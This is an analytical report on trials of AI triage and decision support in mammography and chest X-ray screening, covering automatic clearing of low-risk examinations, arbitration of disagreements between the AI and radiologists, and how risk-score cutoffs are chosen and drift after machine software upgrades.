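Some signs suggest that the human check was weaker than it could have been. In the AI group, where at least one reader used the software and could see the "normal" mark, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 marked examinations. In the control group, where the AI had classified the images but the readers worked without its software, they found 2.3. Readers who know that the AI has cleared an examination may look less carefully. However, the comparison rests on only 20 cancers against 25, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software. If the effect is real, the 45 cancers understate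 what attentive readers would find, and readers who merely confirm the AI's verdict contribute less than their hours of work suggest.

PRAIM followed women for a minimum of 200 days, which is too short to count the interval cancers among these examinations.

### The Córdoba trial

The AITIC trial, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot in Córdoba, Spain, was designed to evaluate clearing prospectively. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports the results for 31,301 women screened between March 2022 and January 2024. Every examination went through two procedures in parallel. In one, two radiologists read it independently without AI. In the other, Transpara classified it by risk. Low-risk examinations counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

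The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings than standard reading. It detected 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, against 6.3 for standard reading, an increase of 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). Its recall rate was 14.8% higher (9.0% to 20.6%) and failed the trial's noninferiority test. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the recall rates as 4.8% for standard reading and 5.5% for the AI strategy, but wrongly describes the result as noninferior.

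As in MASAI, the extra cancers must have come from the AI support rather than the skipped readings, and here the extra recalls must have too. Radiologists had that support on the remaining third of the examinations, and it must also have made up for any cancers missed in the examinations no human read. A programme could keep the support, have radiologists read every examination, and find at least as many cancers.

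The rise in recalls is unusual for this kind of rule. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis of more than a million examinations, found that triage designs reduced recalls by an average of 11%. These included designs in which no human reads the low-risk examinations.

#### Mammography and tomosynthesis

About 45% of the women in AITIC had digital breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays taken from several angles into images of thin slices of the breast. Radiologists take longer to read these examinations than standard mammograms, so skipping one saves more time.

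| | Mammography | Tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 17,333 | 13,968 |
| Change in readings | −62.1% | −65.5% |
| Change in cancers detected | +1.6 per 1,000 | Stable |
| Change in recall rate | +1.3 percentage points | Stable |

The mammography figures amount to about 28 more cancers and 225 more recalls, nearly all of the difference between the two strategies. With tomosynthesis, the AI strategy saved labour but changed little else, possibly because the slices already show radiologists most of what the AI would have flagged. But if the women who had tomosynthesis had cancer at the trial's average rate, standard reading found only about 90 cancers among them, so the "stable" result is also consistent with a moderate gain or loss.

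#### Cancers among the cleared women

ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. The company makes Transpara, so it has an interest in the comparison. The two counts imply that the AI strategy found 43 more cancers, while the published detection rates imply about 30 more, perhaps because the figures are based on different definitions of a missed cancer.

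The 11 cancers should include every one that standard readers found in an examination the AI had cleared, but some may have been in examinations that radiologists read with AI support and passed. The AI therefore wrongly cleared at most 11 detectable cancers in about 19,900 examinations, or 0.55 per 1,000 examinations. The rate was 0.17 in PRAIM and 0.2 in MASAI for scores of 1 to 7.

Ten of the 11 cancers had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers. If the programme had kept a single reader for the cleared women, that reader would have had roughly an even chance of catching each of those ten, and so would have caught perhaps six of the 11 at most.

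#### What a paired design can measure

AITIC used both strategies on the same women, so the difference in detection depends only on the cancers that one strategy found and the other missed. This makes the comparison more precise than it would be with separate groups, as in MASAI, where chance could have put more women with cancer in one group than in the other. The added precision helps to explain how 31,301 women were enough to show a gain of 15%.

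However, AITIC did not test what happens to women whose examinations go unread, because two radiologists read every cleared examination as part of the standard strategy. When they found a cancer in one, the woman was diagnosed and could be treated. The trial counted that cancer as a miss for the AI strategy, but nobody can know whether, without the radiologists' reading, it would have caused symptoms within months, grown slowly until the next screen, or done no harm. The trial also cannot compare interval cancers between the strategies, because a cancer that either strategy found could no longer become one.

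The design also cannot show how people would behave if the AI really cleared examinations without a human reading them. Radiologists might read the remaining examinations differently if they knew that no colleague was checking the cleared ones. Women might be less willing to attend screening. They might also ignore a lump because their result was normal, or trust that result less and see a doctor sooner.

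A randomised trial could assign low-scoring examinations to either ordinary double reading or no reading, and then count interval cancers. At the Norwegian rates, double reading would leave about 0.75 interval cancers per 1,000 low-scoring women. No reading would raise that to about 0.91 if every cancer that double reading would have caught surfaced before the next screen. The trial would need about half a million low-scoring women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A smaller trial could still rule out a much larger harm.

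### Chest X-rays and photographs of the retina

Chest X-rays are harder to clear than mammograms. A chest X-ray can show many kinds of abnormality and is often taken because the patient has symptoms, whereas most women screened with mammograms are healthy and the AI has only one disease to look for. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* found that AI systems cleared between 15.0% and 99.8% of X-rays, with an average of 42.3%. Their average sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 97.8%.

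AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a test of ChestLink, a Lithuanian product. ChestLink cleared 9,821 (26.5%) of the 37,048 X-rays that clinicians had reported as normal. It also classified as normal 426 X-rays on which clinicians had reported an abnormality, equal to 4.3% of the 9,821. The researchers judged 15 of these disagreements, equal to 0.15% of the 9,821, to be clinically significant.

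That is about 1.5 important disagreements per 1,000 cleared X-rays, nine times the rate at which German radiologists found cancers in mammograms marked normal. The comparison is rough, because a significant finding on a chest X-ray may be less serious than cancer. The clinicians' reports may also be wrong. In the same review, radiologists' sensitivity on chest X-rays ranged from 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on their experience and the disease.

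As with conformal triage, a low miss rate among cleared patients may only mean that the disease is rare. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, another review, gives an example from an emergency department, where four of 346 chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung. The AI found three of the four, and its negative predictive value was 99.7%. Declaring all 346 patients free of the condition without reading any X-rays would have given a value of 98.8%. For mammography, too, the share of all cancers that the AI clears, such as the 1.6% in Norway and Germany, is more informative than the miss rate among cleared patients.

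A missed finding is more likely to be discovered after a chest X-ray than after breast screening, however, because the doctor who requested the X-ray is still treating the patient and might notice symptoms that contradict the result. In breast screening, no doctor is already treating the patient for such symptoms. The workflow proposed in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* would let the requesting doctor ask a radiologist to review any X-ray the AI had cleared.

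Researchers in England have tested AI on diabetic eye screening, in which human graders check photographs of the retina for retinopathy. They invited 25 companies to submit systems and eight accepted, according to The Ophthalmologist's *World-first platform sets new standard for fair and transparent AI evaluation*. They ran each system on 1.2 million images from a screening programme in north-east London. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) reports that the systems had high sensitivity for medium-risk and high-risk disease and performed equitably across population subgroups.

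The emphasis on medium and high risk reflects how serious a miss would be. If a screen misses early retinopathy, the next one will often still catch it in time, but a patient whose advanced disease is missed can lose their sight. A breast screening programme could likewise judge its cleared cancers by how many were fast-growing, but each study had only 11 or 15 cleared cancers, which is too few to tell. Eye screening has also used automation for longer. Scotland's programme has used an older, rule-based grading program for over a decade.

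As in AITIC, these comparisons relied on humans having read the images. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used a silent trial, in which the AI analyses new patients' images but its answers do not affect their care. This design avoids the selection problems of old data, but it doesn't show what happens to patients when no human reads their images.

### Is the last reader worth keeping?

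The case for clearing low-risk examinations depends mainly on saving radiologists' time, and the German figures make it look strong. A programme with 126 hours of a radiologist's time would probably prevent more harm by using them on almost anything other than examinations marked normal. Clearing may also help radiologists read the remaining examinations better. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that abnormalities are easier to detect when they are more frequent, and clearing scores 1 to 5 would raise the cancer rate among the examinations Norwegian readers see from about 6 to 14 per 1,000. No study described here has shown that this improves their reading.

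A large time saving requires that nobody opens the image, because merely showing radiologists the AI's verdict saves much less time. The review with the collapsed-lung example describes a study in which AI cut the reading time for chest X-rays by 1.5 seconds each, or 7.8 hours over 18,680 X-rays.

How much that saving matters depends on the service. In Britain, delays in reporting chest X-rays are a danger to patients. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* cites a 30% shortfall in radiologists and about 330,000 X-rays that had waited more than 30 days for a report. A service with such delays has to weigh an occasional AI error against a serious finding that nobody sees for a month.

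Reading puts less pressure on breast screening in Norway. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* calculates that screen-reading for the whole country took 6.5 person-years in 2024, about 9% of the work of radiologists at the country's breast centres. If AI cleared 58% of examinations, it would save at most four person-years, and probably nearer three, since normal examinations are quick to read. That is about 5% of those radiologists' time nationally, which would help but would not solve a staff shortage.

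However, without the last reader, screening would miss the cancers that reader finds, about one in 60 of those it now detects. Keeping one reader for women with low scores would catch some of these cancers, and it costs half as much as keeping two.

The last reader also protects against errors that past data cannot predict. One radiologist's mistakes affect the images she reads, but a faulty software update or a new X-ray machine could make the AI clear cancers throughout a programme. Humans reading the low-scoring examinations would start finding cancers there and could raise the alarm within weeks, whereas without them the first sign would be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later. A programme could get much of this protection by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared examinations. The sample would have to be large, because at PRAIM's rate 10,000 cleared examinations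 would normally contain about two detectable cancers.

Trust and responsibility are harder to measure. The preference for a human reader that Verboom described applies here too, and Allegretto reports that the AITIC investigators called for further study of the legal and safety questions. If two radiologists miss a cancer, the hospital can examine how they read the images and answer for their judgement, but if the AI cleared the images automatically, the hospital can answer only for its decision to leave them unread. ScreenPoint Medical notes that neither Transpara's US clearance nor its European certificate covers autonomous use.

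A cautious programme could clear fewer than half of its examinations by starting with only those that score 1 and keeping one reader for the scores just above. In the Norwegian sample, this would have removed nearly a quarter of the negative examinations and three of the 949 screen-detected cancers. Extending the rule from scores of 1–5 to 1–7 would have removed another 15% of the negative examinations and 11 more cancers, so that step would have saved less work and lost more cancers than clearing only scores of 1.

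## What happens when the AI and the reader disagree?

In routing by disagreement, a radiologist and the AI each judge the same examination, and only examinations on which they differ get extra human attention. Triage and automatic clearing sort examinations earlier, before anyone has read them.

A disagreement rule uses more information than a sorting rule, which has only the AI's score. It also has the verdict of a radiologist, who may have compared the images with earlier ones. However, at least one person must read every examination. The rule also cannot detect mistakes that the radiologist and the AI share. If both miss a cancer, nobody looks again. When they disagree, someone has to decide which is right, and the benefit of the AI depends on how well that person decides.

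### An alert after the reader has decided

Leibig and colleagues call their two-cutoff method decision referral. In the version they propose for clinics, examinations the AI labels normal come with a prefilled normal report, and the safety-net warning appears only after the radiologist has given a suspicious examination a low score.

They tested the method on 2,793 screen-detected cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two German sites that had supplied no training images. The last two rows of the table show the results with different cutoffs.

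| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly labelled normal by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Decision referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, fewest false alarms | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, most cancers found | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI was less accurate than the radiologist overall, but combining the two worked better than using either alone because the AI outperformed the radiologist on the examinations where it was confident.

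This was a simulation in which every confident AI call was final. A normal label cleared the woman even if she had cancer, and a warning always counted as a suspicious verdict. Leibig and colleagues point out that radiologists would improve on these results by correcting the AI's errors. But radiologists may also reject correct warnings, which would make the results worse. The test included only cancers that double reading had found, so it could not show whether warnings would catch cancers that both original readers missed. Vara, the company that makes the AI, funded the study.

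Decision referral protects the radiologist from uncertain advice by withholding it. The warning also comes after she has formed her own opinion, and it can only prompt her to look again at an examination she was about to pass as normal. A wrong warning may cause a needless recall, but it cannot prevent a recall she would have made.

The normal label lacks this protection, because she sees it before she reads and may then look less carefully.

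### The alert in German screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the PRAIM study, tested decision referral in routine care with 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Each examination had two readers, who could choose between ordinary viewing software and Vara's. The AI group consisted of examinations that at least one reader reported in Vara's viewer.

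After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group. The recall rates were 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000, a difference that chance could explain. Of the women recalled, 17.9% had cancer in the AI group and 14.9% in the control group.

The AI rated 3,959 examinations in the AI group as highly suspicious. In 2,233 of them, a radiologist called the images normal and then saw an alert. Radiologists changed their verdict in 1,077 of these cases, or 48%. After consensus, 541 of the women were recalled and 204 had cancer. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts shown, and 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group.

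The investigators' claim that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed is probably too strong. Every examination had two readers, and for 59% of the women in the AI group only one of them used Vara's viewer. The other radiologist may already have marked some of the 204 cancers as suspicious.

It is also unclear how many of the extra cancers needed to be found. Detection of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, was not statistically significant. Detection of the most aggressive grade of invasive cancer fell slightly, from 0.8 to 0.6 per 1,000. As in MASAI, only longer follow-up can distinguish earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis.

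Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Some of those rejections probably spared healthy women a recall, and others may have left a cancer undetected. The investigators plan to count the cancers in this group after two to three years.

### When radiologists choose their own cases

PRAIM was not randomised, and the radiologists' freedom to choose a viewer created a serious bias. The AI's "normal" tag appeared in the worklist before anyone opened the images. Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because Vara's viewer could not enlarge all four images at once for part of the study, and because marks made in one viewer did not display properly in another at the consensus meeting. As a result, the AI group contained too many women who were obviously healthy.

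Suppose two radiologists read 1,000 examinations tagged normal, with no cancers, and 1,000 untagged ones, with 15 cancers. They use the AI viewer for 80% of the tagged examinations and 20% of the untagged ones, and it has no effect on what they find. The 1,000 examinations read with the viewer (the AI group) then include 3 cancers, and the 1,000 read without it (the control group) include 12, so the AI appears to miss three-quarters of cancers.

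The investigators corrected for this with propensity scores and overlap weighting. A propensity score is the estimated probability that an examination would be read with the AI, given which radiologists read it and whether it had a normal tag. Overlap weighting then weights each examination by its probability of being in the other group. In the example, the 800 tagged examinations in the AI group get a weight of 0.2 and the 200 untagged ones a weight of 0.8, so each set counts as 160. The control group also comes to 160 of each, and after weighting both groups have 7.5 cancers per 1,000. Radiologists who almost always or almost never used the AI contribute little, because nearly all their examinations fall in one group.

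The adjustment changed the results a great deal.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations tagged normal | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers per 1,000, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers per 1,000, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

Before adjustment, the AI group had 16% more recalls than the control group, and after adjustment it had slightly fewer. The normal tags cannot explain that reversal, since a group with more healthy-looking examinations should have had fewer recalls before adjustment. The radiologists who used the AI most must recall more women in general.

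The claim that the AI found more cancers without more recalls depends on the adjustment. Several checks support the claim. Adjusting for each radiologist separately gave nearly the same answer, and a placebo analysis, which should have shown no effect, found a difference of only 0.8%. But its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so bias could still account for half of the 17.6% gain. The investigators also had to replace their original analysis plan when they learned how radiologists were using the software.

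Any remaining bias may well work against the AI. The adjustment accounts for whether an examination was tagged normal, but not for how suspicious the untagged ones looked. If radiologists moved the most suspicious of these to their usual viewer, the AI group would still have had too few cancers to find.

### AI as one of two readers

The AI can also replace a second reader, and its flag can send an examination to consensus discussion. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the main results of ScreenTrustCAD, which tested this arrangement at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI product from Lunit each read the mammograms of about 55,000 women, and a flag from any of the three led to a consensus discussion. This let the investigators compare different combinations of readers on the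 same women.

*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* (Pesapane, Nicosia and colleagues, 2025) reports that one radiologist plus the AI found 261 cancers, while two radiologists found 250. Adding the AI to both radiologists found about 8% more cancers than the two radiologists alone. According to the PRAIM investigators' summary of the trial, one radiologist plus the AI produced 4% fewer recalls than two radiologists. The trial counted cancers diagnosed within three months of the mammogram, so these results do not include interval cancers.

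The effect of replacing a human reader with AI depends on which reader it replaces. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024), in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, simulated replacing either the first or the second reader on 249,402 Danish examinations. Replacing the first reader made no significant difference to sensitivity, but replacing the second lowered it by 1.58 percentage points, or about 32 of the 2,033 cancers, because the second readers in this region were more experienced and more accurate. Either change cut human readings by about 49%.

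Elhakim and colleagues also simulated having the AI sort examinations before anyone read them. The AI cleared the low-risk examinations and recalled the high-risk women, and the original double reading decided the rest. This saved about as many readings and raised sensitivity by 1.33 points. Sensitivity may have risen partly because no human could overrule the AI's high-risk calls. The researchers also chose the cutoffs on the same examinations they used for the test, which tends to overstate the AI's performance.

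In the two replacement scenarios, the AI often disagreed with a radiologist about an examination that had never gone to arbitration. Elhakim and colleagues filled in the missing arbitration decisions by assuming that arbitrators would be as accurate on the new disagreements as on the old ones. Evidence from real arbitrators suggests this assumption is optimistic.

### Cancers that the AI flags and humans dismiss

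A follow-up of ScreenTrustCAD examined how the consensus discussion handled flags from different sources. The recall rates and cancer yields in the table come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and most of the counts come from Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*. The counts in the last row follow by subtraction, and the last column is calculated from the others.

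| Flagged by | Examinations discussed | Women recalled | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 100 discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 22% | 1.0 |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 25% | 9.7 |
| All three | about 480 | about 395 (82.6%) | 34.2% | 28 |

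The consensus discussion was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged by the AI alone, but it found half as many cancers in the first group, based on only 9 cancers against 19. When two radiologists agreed without the AI, most of the women were recalled and very few had cancer. When the AI agreed with one radiologist, fewer women were recalled, and the share of them with cancer was ten times as large.

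The investigators suspect that radiologists trusted a colleague's flag more than the AI's. This would explain the figures, but a high yield among recalled women does not prove that radiologists demanded more evidence for the AI's flags in the consensus discussion. If the AI's flags were mostly obvious false alarms and fairly clear cancers, readers who applied the same standard to every flag would recall few of these women and find cancer in many of those they recalled. The investigators also acknowledge that the signs the AI flagged may have been subtler.

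The investigators have not yet reported what happened to the 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged and whom the consensus discussion did not recall. Diagnostic Imaging describes a 55-year-old woman whom the AI had flagged with a score of 73. She was not recalled, and doctors later diagnosed an invasive cancer that had spread to a lymph node. The investigators plan to count such cases once enough time has passed for interval cancers to appear.

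#### A British test with known outcomes

British researchers could count the dismissed cancers because they used old examinations with 39 months of follow-up. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a simulation, without real arbitrators, in which using Google's AI as the second reader raised cancer detection by 17.7%. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) then had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 cases from two London centres. Cancer detection was 7.8 per 1,000 with the AI and 7.6 with two human readers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

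The gain disappeared at arbitration. In the table, a cancer counts as flagged before arbitration if either reader wanted to recall the woman.

| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screen (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
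| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

When the AI was the second reader, one of the two readers flagged 124 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, but arbitration upheld only 31 of those flags.

Across all types, arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer and, correctly, on 2,307 healthy women. Recalling everyone in both groups would have raised the recall rate from 3.9% to about 9%, and at most one in 26 of the additional women would have been found to have cancer. The true proportion would probably have been lower, because in 36 of 84 dismissed cancers with a known location, the AI had marked only other places, and further tests there might have found nothing.

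In another 20 of the 84, the AI marked both the cancer and healthy tissue, which made the correct mark less convincing. About three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use. An arbitrator who saw that a patch had not changed since the last screen had a good but sometimes misleading reason to dismiss it.

More disagreements also mean more work. Arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and from 2,558 to 3,125 at the other, which already arbitrated every proposed recall. Warren and colleagues assumed that one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. On that assumption, the AI still saved 36% of reading time at the first centre and 44% at the second.

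### Telling a missed cancer from a false alarm

Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI) on screening*, studied the difficulty arbitrators face. They selected 120 Norwegian screening examinations that two AI models had both scored in the top 5%, although the women had no cancer within six years. They compared these with 120 equally high-scoring examinations that did show cancer. Two experienced radiologists reviewed the areas the AI had marked.

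Some findings were easy to classify. A mass with spikes radiating from its edge appeared in 29% of the cancers and in none of the false alarms. Calcifications, which are small specks of calcium, were much harder to classify. They were the only finding in 72% of one model's false alarms, but also in 25% of the cancers.

In this programme, about one in ten high-scoring examinations shows cancer. If the samples are typical, 1,000 such examinations would include about 670 with calcifications alone, of which 25 would show cancer. A radiologist who dismissed all 670 would be right 96% of the time but would miss a quarter of the cancers the AI had flagged.

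The shape of the calcifications helps separate false alarms from cancers, but can't fully do so. Faint, shapeless calcifications were typical of the false alarms and varied, irregular ones were typical of the cancers, but 10 of the 120 cancers had the faint, shapeless kind.

The reviewers scored false alarms as normal far more often when they could compare the images with an earlier mammogram. They had a previous screen for half of the false alarms and scored 93% of these as normal. They had no earlier images for the other half and scored only 58% as normal. They gave the remaining 42% a score of 2 or higher, which in Norway sends an examination to consensus, even though they knew that none of the women had cancer.

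Real arbitration is probably harder than the review suggests. Radiologists had caught all 120 cancers at screening, and the cancers that readers dismiss are likely to look more like the false alarms.

Warren and colleagues suggest improving the AI by having it use earlier mammograms, make fewer unnecessary marks, and show what type of lesion it suspects and how confident it is. Other possible remedies limit readers' freedom to dismiss a flag. Women with the very highest scores could go straight to recall, and MASAI's instruction for extra-high-risk examinations came close to requiring this. For the doubtful flags in between, Warren and colleagues mention additional imaging or an earlier next screen, so that readers wouldn't have to settle the disagreement from a single set of mammograms.

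## How are risk-score cutoffs chosen, and when must they be reset?

Triage, automatic clearing and AI alerts all depend on cutoffs. A cutoff that works well at one site can work badly at another, or stop working well at the same site, because the same score can indicate different levels of risk on different makes of X-ray machine or after a software update.

### Four ways to choose

A screening unit can fix the share of examinations above the cutoff. If it has enough radiologists to read a tenth of its examinations twice, it can rank recent examinations by score and put the cutoff where the top tenth begins. This controls the workload, but the number of cancers above the cutoff depends on how well the AI ranks the examinations. Hovda and colleagues evaluated just over a million Norwegian examinations and found 63.5% of the screen-detected cancers in the top 1% of scores, 81.5% in the top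 3% and 92.8% in the top 10%.

A unit most concerned about missed cancers can instead set a target sensitivity and choose the highest cutoff that keeps, say, 98% of cancers above it. It must also decide which cancers count toward that target. When Hovda and colleagues put the cutoff halfway up the ranking, 0.4% of screen-detected cancers and 18.9% of interval cancers fell below it. No useful cutoff would keep 98% of both kinds above it.

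The length of follow-up also affects the target. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, compared three AI systems with double reading on Swedish screening data. The radiologists' sensitivity was 93% for cancers diagnosed within 12 months of the examination and 54% for those diagnosed within 36 months. The 12-month figure was higher because the radiologists had found most of those cancers themselves. The AI systems performed about as well as the radiologists on the 36-month count, but would have produced many more false positives if set to match them on the 12-month count. A unit that wants its AI to match its radiologists will therefore set a much lower cutoff if it uses short follow-up.

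A target recall rate suits a service that must limit needless tests. If the AI alone decides whom to recall, setting this target is the same as fixing the share of examinations to flag. If radiologists decide, the recall rate also depends on how they respond to the AI. MASAI's radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 women with an extra-high-risk flag (39%), whereas in ScreenTrustCAD only 4.6% of the women flagged by the AI alone were recalled after consensus discussion. The two kinds of flag differ, but the gap shows why a unit cannot predict its recall rate from scores alone.

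The remaining method weighs costs against benefits. Let *q* be the chance that a second reading finds a cancer the first reader missed, *V* the value of finding it, and *C* the cost of the reading. The unit should drop the second reading when

*q* × *V* < *C*.

In the earlier estimate for MASAI, finding one additional cancer took about 120 second readings at a score of 10, 1,600 at scores of 8 and 9, and 38,000 at scores of 1 to 7. MASAI kept the second reading only at a score of 10, which makes sense if finding another cancer is worth between 120 and 1,600 readings. At 50 examinations an hour, 1,600 readings take 32 hours. Many people would think a cancer worth that much of a radiologist's time, and on that view MASAI should have kept the second reading at scores of 8 and 9 too. The arguments for dropping it there are that the 1,600 readings would also lead to eight or nine needless recalls,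 and that some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm.

The formula applies to the examinations next to the cutoff, because only those change streams when the cutoff moves. The Norwegian data show how much this matters for a programme that wants to leave its lowest-scoring examinations unread. The table divides the ranked examinations into slices.

| Position in the ranking | Examinations | Screen-detected cancers | Examinations per cancer |
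|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 509,000 | 21 | 24,200 |
| 50–70% | 203,000 | 86 | 2,400 |
| 70–80% | 102,000 | 93 | 1,100 |
| 80–90% | 102,000 | 223 | 460 |
| Highest 10% | 102,000 | 5,554 | 18 |

If the programme is willing to read up to 2,000 examinations to find one cancer, it should clear the 70% with the lowest risk scores and read the rest. If it instead set the cutoff by the average cancer rate among all cleared examinations, it would clear the lowest 90%, because they contain one cancer per 2,160 examinations, and it would miss 316 more cancers.

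Some statistical methods for setting cutoffs imply a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms that nobody chose. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, set cutoffs for a Swiss programme with the Youden index, which picks the score where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. Their data contained 130 women with cancer and 22,543 without, so the index gives one missed cancer the same weight as about 173 false alarms. The resulting cutoff flagged 18.6% of examinations, three times the share that the programme's radiologists send to consensus review.

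### Why MASAI's top score held 7% of examinations

MASAI used a fixed share, but 7.2% of examinations received the top score instead of the intended 10%. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* explains that Transpara gives raw scores from 0 to 98 and converts the highest one in the examination to a ten-point scale. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that in version 1.7, any region with a raw score of 60 or more gives the examination a 10. Unless someone recalibrates that conversion for a site, the share of examinations that score 10 depends on the women screened and the images taken there.

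The same version worked as intended in Norway. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* that it gave a score of 10 to 10.1% of 117,709 examinations. The Swedish women were younger on average, and their mammograms came from GE machines rather than the Siemens machines used in Norway. Either difference could explain why the two countries' results differed.

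The shortfall probably did little harm. Giving a full tenth of examinations a second reading would have added about 1,100 readings, reduced the saving in readings from 44% to 43%, and perhaps found one more cancer. But MASAI's results for interval cancers come from a rule that gave 7% of examinations a second reading. A programme whose machines give 12% of examinations a score of 10 would be using a different rule, even with the same cutoff.

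Lång and colleagues based the cutoff for the extra-high-risk flag on scores in their own screening population, rather than on the maker's scale. They chose 9.8 to select the top 1%. This flagged 1.2% of examinations, much closer to the intended share.

A cutoff can also flag more patients than intended. *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* describes a hospital that used Mirai, a model that predicts breast cancer risk, to select the tenth of patients at highest risk. The cutoff came from earlier data and flagged 525 of 4,145 women (12.7%), about 110 more than expected and too many to be explained by chance.

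### How many examinations to collect

A unit can set a share-based cutoff from scores alone, without waiting for diagnoses. With about 3,500 recent examinations, a cutoff meant to flag the top 10% will usually flag between 9% and 11%. A unit that screens 50,000 women a year collects that many examinations in under four weeks. For the top 1%, getting within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 examinations.

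A target sensitivity requires far more examinations, because only women with cancer count toward sensitivity. Suppose a unit wants to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2% of cancers fall below its cutoff. If the true share were 2%, the chance that none of *n* cancers fell below would be 0.98 to the power of *n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 149. The unit needs 149 cancers, all above the cutoff. At 5 cancers per 1,000 examinations, that takes about 30,000 examinations. If one cancer falls below, the unit needs 236 cancers, or about 47,000 examinations.

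Even those numbers are optimistic, because a good cutoff can easily fail the test. If 1% of cancers truly score below the cutoff, there is only a 22% chance that a sample of 149 cancers will include none of them. In the Norwegian data, 1.8% of the 5,977 screen-detected cancers were in the lowest 70% of scores. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is 2.1%, so nearly 6,000 cancers were not enough to show that the share is below 2%.

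Most single hospitals will therefore have to set their cutoffs by share of cases and rely on larger studies for evidence about cancers that score below those cutoffs. This works only if the larger studies used the same AI version on similar images.

### A software upgrade in Scotland

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, tested what happens when a hospital adopts a cutoff set elsewhere. They ran Mia, a commercial AI, on three years of examinations from NHS Grampian's screening service in Scotland. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and its maker, Kheiron, had set the cutoff for recall at 0.1117. The service's five X-ray machines were all of a model on which nobody had evaluated Mia.

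At that cutoff, Mia would have recalled 48.3% of women, compared with the service's 5.0%. Yet Mia ranked the examinations well, with an area under the curve of 0.95, so the problem was mainly the cutoff. The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 local examinations, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer, and the company calculated a new cutoff of 0.2938.

When the researchers plotted Mia's monthly recall rate for each machine, they saw sudden jumps. The AI had not changed at those points, but the image files showed that the machines' own software had changed from version 1.7 to 1.8.

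| | Machine software 1.7 | Machine software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia's monthly recall rate at 0.2938 | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First radiologist's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| Cutoff after a second recalibration | 0.2712 | 0.4319 |

The upgrade roughly tripled the AI's recalls but made no visible difference to the radiologists. A hospital could easily have overlooked it, because the radiologists would have had no reason to complain. Four of the machines got the upgrade at different times, so a chart of the AI's recalls across the whole service would have shown a gradual rise instead of a clear jump.

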